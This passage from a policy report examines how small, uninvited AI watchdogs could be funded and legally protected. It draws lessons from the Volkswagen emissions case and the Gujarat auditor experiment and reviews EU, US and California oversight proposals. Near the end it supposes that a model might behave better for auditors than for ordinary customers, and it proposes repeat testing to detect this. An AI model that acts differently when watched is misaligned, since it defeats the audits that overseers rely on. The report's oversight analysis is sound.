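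In return, a $250,000 partner gets ten votes on which exposed services Shadowserver scans for and a $10,000 partner gets one, though urgent needs take priority (Shadowserver, 2026). This seems acceptable for an organisation that mostly helps its partners find attackers. An AI watchdog could copy the membership model, but it would have little independence left if it gave OpenAI ten votes on which questions to ask ChatGPT. It should exclude AI companies from such votes or sell no votes.

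An AI watchdog also could not count on a similar rescue. By 2020 Shadowserver had worked for more than 15 years with governments, police forces and security companies that relied on its data. A three-person watchdog might lose its only grant before it had many users to notice the loss.

### How a small contract exposed Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned its study of diesel cars to show European lawmakers that diesels sold in the United States could be clean, not to look for fraud. Cars in Europe produced far more nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, on the road than in official laboratory tests. The ICCT looked to the United States because its limits were stricter.

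The International Council on Clean Transportation asked for proposals in November 2012. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $193,662 with several options and received $69,387. The award was close to the $67,000 yearly budget of the small AI watchdog in the earlier example.

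The team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 in spring 2013. They fitted each car with portable equipment that measured its exhaust as it drove. They drove the cars along five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and steep hills. They also drove one car almost 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways between California and Washington State.

The team also tested both Volkswagens on rollers in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator. There the cars produced 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, below the limit of about 0.04. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to West Virginia University's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

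The result was hard to dismiss, even though the researchers tested only three cars. They had compared their portable equipment with the laboratory's instruments, so they had good reason to trust its readings. According to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen's emissions testing defeat device in 2014*, the BMW's average emissions were at or below the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet the standard on real roads. The excess emissions were also so large that the team didn't need hundreds of cars to detect them.

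The researchers presented their data in San Diego in March 2014, with staff from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the audience. They had found excess emissions but not the cause. California's regulator and the EPA investigated, and in December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall. California then tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted far too much. The regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models for sale until the company explained the results.

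On 3 September 2015, 17 months after the presentation, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to California's regulator that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that recognised official tests and reduced emissions only during them. The two regulators issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September, and Volkswagen's chief executive resigned a week later. The fraud affected about half a million vehicles in the United States, according to ICCT, and about 11 million worldwide.

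The regulators' routine checks had missed this. The EPA tested only a few dozen cars a year, and the software was designed to pass laboratory tests. A small outside group found the problem because it measured what the cars did in ordinary use. AI watchdogs have a similar reason to test models through ordinary accounts, even when a company offers them a special one.

### Do AI watchdogs have the same advantages?

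The table compares the two product testers with a small watchdog that tests AI models as an ordinary customer.

| Condition | NSS Labs | Volkswagen study | AI watchdog in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to buy and test the product | Disputed; licences restricted tests | Yes | Mostly, through an API |
| Stable product | No, frequent updates | Yes | Rarely certain |
| Public standard to compare against | None for how well a product must work | Legal emissions limit | None for most questions |
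| Several funders | Many customers, but mostly in the industry it tested | No, one contract | Often one or two grants |
| Regulator able to compel answers | No | Yes | Partly in Europe, weaker in the United States |

The university didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, and Volkswagen couldn't take a car back after a bad result. An AI watchdog can buy queries just as easily, but unless the model's weights are downloadable, it has no copy of its own and the company can cut off its access by closing its account.

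Regulators could check the university's findings because thousands of the same cars were still on the road. But an AI company can replace a model before a regulator has checked a watchdog's findings. Nobody can then retest the old model, though saved answers and change detectors provide some evidence of what it did.

Car testers had a public standard in the legal emissions limit, so a result of fifteen times that limit was easy to understand and hard to excuse. A finding that ChatGPT refused 12 percent of a watchdog's questions about abortion would be harder to interpret and easier to excuse, because no law sets an acceptable rate. A watchdog can rank models against each other, as NSS did with security products, but the best model in a ranking might still be bad. It can also check whether a developer kept its own promises, such as a commitment to keep a pinned version unchanged. A broken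 promise is a stronger finding than a low rank, but the company decides what to promise and can rewrite it later.

The Volkswagen study shows that one funder can be enough for a single discovery if that funder has no stake in the product. The university finished its measurements within three months and didn't have to keep a service running. A watchdog that tests models every week is more like Shadowserver, and losing one sponsor can end its record. Having many funders from the same industry, as NSS did, doesn't solve the problem either, because they can all turn against the tester for the same reason.

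**A regulator** was probably the decisive advantage, since Volkswagen might never have admitted the fraud if it could have kept selling cars without an explanation. No American agency has to approve a chatbot before it goes on sale. The FTC can demand documents from a company only if it suspects a violation such as deception or unfair competition, and a rise in a chatbot's refusals is usually neither. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can demand information from X about Grok and from OpenAI about ChatGPT, and it can fine both companies. These powers are the closest equivalent to the one that worked on Volkswagen, but they cover only systemic risks on very large services, and the Commission's investigation of Grok was still open after more than ten months.

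## Which reforms would help small watchdogs?

Most of the large reforms proposed or adopted by late 2026 would mainly help invited evaluators, by giving them deeper access to models or more paid work. Uninvited monitors would gain more from cheaper steps, such as public logs of model changes and legal protection for good-faith testing. Those steps wouldn't pay salaries, but a shared industry fund could if its rules let small groups apply.

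### What the EU's code of practice offers evaluators

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how they can do this. Companies may also show that they comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

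Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model before its release, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe enough, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. The think tank interface recommended a similar rule, with an exemption if a four-week search failed. It argued that a firm requirement would encourage new evaluators to enter the market.

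The code's terms for testing after release are more useful to watchdogs. Signatories promise a suitable number of independent evaluators:

- free access to the most capable released version of the model, and to a version with the fewest safeguards
- no training on the evaluators' prompts or the model's replies without their permission
- no lawsuits or account bans over testing or publication, as long as evaluators protect user data, don't disrupt the service and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws
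- no delay to publication of more than 30 working days, except in unusual cases

These terms cover three of a small watchdog's five needs: permission, queries and protection. But each company selects evaluators using its own published criteria, so a watchdog that accepts the offer becomes an invited evaluator. The promise not to retaliate seems to cover only selected evaluators, not someone who simply buys queries.

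The code also focuses on four risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A study of chatbots that spread foreign propaganda might count as manipulation research, but a study of refusals to discuss abortion probably would not. Even when research qualifies, a delay of 30 working days (six weeks) is too long for findings about an election.

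### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall, and no watchdog has comparable rights. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, commented on draft rules under which this access would include the model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

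The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. They form a scientific panel that, under the regulation (EUR-Lex), supports enforcement and advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a suspected systemic risk.

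An uninvited monitor could send its findings to the panel, and the Commission could then ask the company which version was running at the time. This would be a good use of a small watchdog's data. But the Act gives a formal right to complain only to businesses that build on a model, so the Commission doesn't have to respond to a watchdog.

The AI Office is also working out how to judge evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed scoring system in July 2026. An evaluator would need to understand the risk in question, be skilled at testing models, and be free from the developer's financial, managerial or operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence. The AI Office says its views may change.

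A small monitor that pays for its own queries should score well on independence, perhaps better than an evaluator that works in a company's offices on free tokens. It would probably score worse on expertise in subjects such as biological weapons. But the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) limited the workshop to evaluators that developers engage. The scores may help a company choose a tester, but they won't give an uninvited monitor any new rights.

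### The White House accord

The United States has no equivalent law. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight each company should have: internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

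The six companies have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and promised to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A firm could assess controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules could bring it business, but the accord does leave this gap. Anthropic could presumably meet its commitment with either METR or Accenture, though their financial ties to Anthropic are very different.

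The accord gives an uninvited monitor none of the five things it needs. If the companies published their auditors' reports, the monitor could at least check some of the claims against the models on sale.

### State and federal bills

In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, surveyed American proposals in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. They range from audits of particular uses of AI to a government body that would approve models before release. Others would put outside testers inside companies or create a market of independent verification organisations, which would certify that a model meets certain requirements.

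California has gone furthest with the last idea. Its governor signed two laws on AI auditing in September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). By January 2028, SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system for recognising verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency.

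Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, sets out the original model in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government sets safety standards, licensed organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and companies volunteer to be checked in return for a mark of trust and more legal certainty. But late amendments removed the state commission that would have developed the standards. They also made clear that no company has to hire a verifier, according to BSA, a software industry group that welcomed the changes but still considered the bill premature. The bill now mainly provides a way to recognise verifiers, which may help a company choose one but doesn't create much demand for them.

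AB 1405 could affect watchdogs more directly if it treated them as auditors. A 2025 draft on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, required auditors to enrol and pay a fee before their first "covered audit", and let the public report auditors for misconduct. A watchdog that publishes its own tests, without certifying anything for a company, probably wouldn't have to enrol. It should still check the final definition, because enrolling could mean paperwork and complaints from the companies it criticises, even if the fee is small.

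A draft federal bill would require large developers to be audited twice a year by state-licensed verifiers that have no direct business relationship with them, according to *Who are independent verification organizations and what do they audit*, a blog post by the AI software vendor Airia. The post adds that the draft doesn't define which developers are large enough to be covered. Compulsory audits would create steady paid work, but mostly for organisations that can handle confidential material.

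Laws that require audits can also achieve little. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their software.

### A pooled industry fund

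Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that AI companies pay into one fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They compare this arrangement to TÜV, a German safety inspection system that grew out of an association more than 20 business owners founded after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. They cite the auditor Arthur Andersen as a warning, because it overlooked fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from Enron.

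Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year would contribute $9.5 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Contributions would rise as companies invested more. Philanthropists could also contribute.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, approve testing methods, and move assessors to a different company after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

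The fund could easily afford small watchdogs. One percent of the smallest contribution is $95,000, which would pay for the $67,000-a-year watchdog in the earlier example for about 17 months. However, Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have strong internal security and experience attacking models. These requirements make sense for assessors who handle unreleased models, but a watchdog that uses an ordinary API account has no company secrets to protect. The fund would need a separate category for monitoring, with lighter security rules and grants that last several years.

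The formula could also let the developers of some of the most widely used models pay too little. Google and Meta build their own data centres, but OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing power, and rent doesn't normally count as capital spending. Basing contributions on total spending on computing would be fairer.

### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar separation between companies and auditors, but with government oversight. A new federal clearinghouse would do four things:

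1. Oversee the firms that audit AI companies.
2. Accredit auditors against minimum standards.
3. Use industry fees to support auditing, including by new organisations.
4. Assign auditors to audits, so that companies can't choose their own.

The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to have federal agencies supervise private auditors, partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make neutral technical oversight by the agencies themselves much harder. *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

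The plan to support new organisations could benefit small watchdogs. But the clearinghouse would assign audits, while watchdogs that work without a company's invitation choose their own questions. To help them, the clearinghouse would also have to give grants for work that no company had requested.

Joining the fee scheme would be voluntary. A company could stay out if it expected a bad result, or leave after getting one, unless membership brought a benefit it couldn't easily give up, such as eligibility for government contracts. The industry fund has the same weakness.

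### The Gujarat experiment

The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat provides good evidence on whether such payment rules work. Gujarat requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, and each factory normally picked and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

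The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Technical staff returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
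4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old audit system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, tiny particles such as soot. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. This suggests that the new rules caused the improvement, rather than differences in honesty between firms.

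Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate readings.

### What carries over to AI

The table compares the Gujarat system with the two proposals.

| | Gujarat experiment | Industry fund | Federal clearinghouse |
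|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets audited | Plants that the law already covered | Companies that join | Companies that opt in |
| Who picks the auditor | Researchers, at random | The fund | The clearinghouse |
| Who pays the auditor | A central pool | The fund, mostly with companies' money | Industry fees |
| How auditors are checked | Repeat measurements, then bonuses for accuracy | Accreditation and rotation | Accreditation and government oversight |

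Both proposals take the choice of auditor away from the company, and the Gujarat result makes it more likely that this would improve invited evaluations. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the effect of each is unknown. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the central pool, in which case a fund without them could bring a smaller improvement.

The regulator in Gujarat could also punish a plant that exceeded a legal limit. An AI company may ignore an honest report on its chatbot's refusals because the report carries no such threat. Random assignment is also harder in AI because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. A fund would have to assign auditors within their specialities, or it might send a biosecurity group to assess political bias.

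No company picks or pays an uninvited monitor, so it doesn't have the problem that the experiment solved. But small watchdogs could do the repeat measurements. Suppose an accredited auditor asks a released model 2,500 questions, and a fund pays a watchdog to repeat 500 of them the same day from an ordinary account. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the queries would cost about $15. A large difference could reveal a careless auditor, or a model that behaves better for auditors than for customers, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less in the laboratory than on the road.

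Watchdogs could also help show when an audit is out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, and that continuous automated monitoring should look for changes, including in how a model behaves through its API. Small watchdogs already know how to monitor API behavior, and doing so requires no access to company secrets. This is probably the best role for them in either scheme.

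### Would accreditation favour large firms?

Accreditation could help small groups that do good work but aren't well known, because it would give them a public mark of quality. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Shea Brown, head of the auditing firm BABL AI, who says clients can't tell which evaluators are competent. Large companies therefore call one of a few well-known evaluators.

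But a large firm can spread the cost of getting that mark over hundreds of clients. The fee can be modest. IEEE, an engineering association, charges new lead assessors $999 a year under its AI ethics programme, about 1.5 percent of the example watchdog's budget. Staff time is the bigger cost. Spending one working day a week on security records, policies and inspections would cost a three-person watchdog about $20,000 a year at the $100,000 salary assumed earlier.

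The rules may also suit businesses better than public-interest groups. Singapore's scheme, described in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*, is for companies that sell testing services, and its advertised benefits include introductions to customers. A watchdog that sells nothing has little reason to join. In the United States, accounting and cybersecurity firms already have long experience of certification, and Desai wants AI assurance to build on that experience.

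Accreditation makes sense for an organisation that receives confidential data or certifies a model for a company, but it should not be required for buying API queries, publishing results or receiving legal protection. A proposal from Brundage and colleagues carries this risk because its legal safe harbours would apply only to auditors who follow established best practices. Large auditing firms would probably help define those practices, and a cheap weekly test might not meet them.

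### Who would control the money?

An industry fund could steer research through its choice of tests, even if it never censored a report. If it mostly approved tests on cyberattacks and biological weapons, it would pay for useful work but leave refusals on political topics or false news unexamined. Companies could also threaten to leave the fund before a difficult decision. These risks would be smaller if contributions were fixed for several years, AI companies had no majority on the board, and watchdogs could spend a share of the budget on questions they chose themselves.

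Government money has different dangers, as the cases of NewsGuard and CCDH suggest. Stan reports that Andrew Ferguson, who as FTC chairman defended the investigation of NewsGuard, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with AI companies. An official with his views might not want a federal clearinghouse to pay for a study of political bias in chatbots.

Officials may also keep their own testing secret. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit over how little federal agencies have revealed about their tests of advanced models. Secrecy can be justified for a weapons test, but outsiders then can't tell whether politics influenced the test questions.

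A clearinghouse could be less exposed to political control if Congress gave it a fixed income from industry fees and staggered its members' terms, though neither measure would fully protect it from a hostile president. An industry fund seems safer for research on politics, and a public body for research that might embarrass the whole industry. A watchdog would be better off with money from both, plus a foundation grant, than relying on any one of them.

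### Four cheaper steps

AI companies could take the following four steps without a new institution, and legislators could require most of them.

Companies could publish **change logs**, with a dated entry whenever they change a model's weights, system prompt, filters or routing, listing the model names and countries affected. Watchdogs could then tell whether a change in behaviour came from a new model or a new filter. Companies may object that details of a filter would help attackers, but an entry could record that a filter changed on 3 December without explaining how. Outside change detectors would still be needed to catch accidental changes.

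Providers could return log probabilities for the first token of an answer, which is all that the 14-cents-a-year detector needs. The main objection is security, because researchers have used log probabilities to extract parts of commercial models. A provider could limit them to a few hundred requests a day per account, which is plenty for hourly checks but should make copying a model much slower.

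**Research credits.** The example watchdog's queries cost about $14,430 a year, so giving 50 such watchdogs free queries would cost the companies about $720,000 a year at list prices. Stan reports that METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits just to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. These amounts are small for the companies. Credits should last for a fixed term, and the company should have no right to approve results or to withdraw credits because of them. A university or foundation could distribute the credits so that the company doesn't choose the recipients. The watchdog should still buy some queries from an ordinary account, in case the company treats the sponsored account differently.

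A **legal safe harbour** would give watchdogs more dependable protection than the voluntary promises researchers asked for in 2024, which a company can withdraw by rewriting its terms. The law could void contract terms that forbid good-faith testing or publication, and require a company that closes a tester's account to give reasons and decide an appeal within, say, five working days. American legislators could start by extending the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which protects reviews by individuals, to nonprofits and small companies. According to Fathom, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, has named legal protection as one of the most useful things legislation could provide.

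Protection should depend on conduct, as in the 2024 proposal. A watchdog that asks a chatbot about an election, then saves and publishes the answers, should not need a licence, a university post or the company's approval.

Change logs and a safe harbour should come first, because they cost little and would help every watchdog, including those that want no money from AI companies. Log probabilities would mostly help groups with some technical skill. Credits would save the example watchdog only about a fifth of its budget, so a fund for continuous monitoring has to pay for staff as well as queries, even when there is no current scandal.
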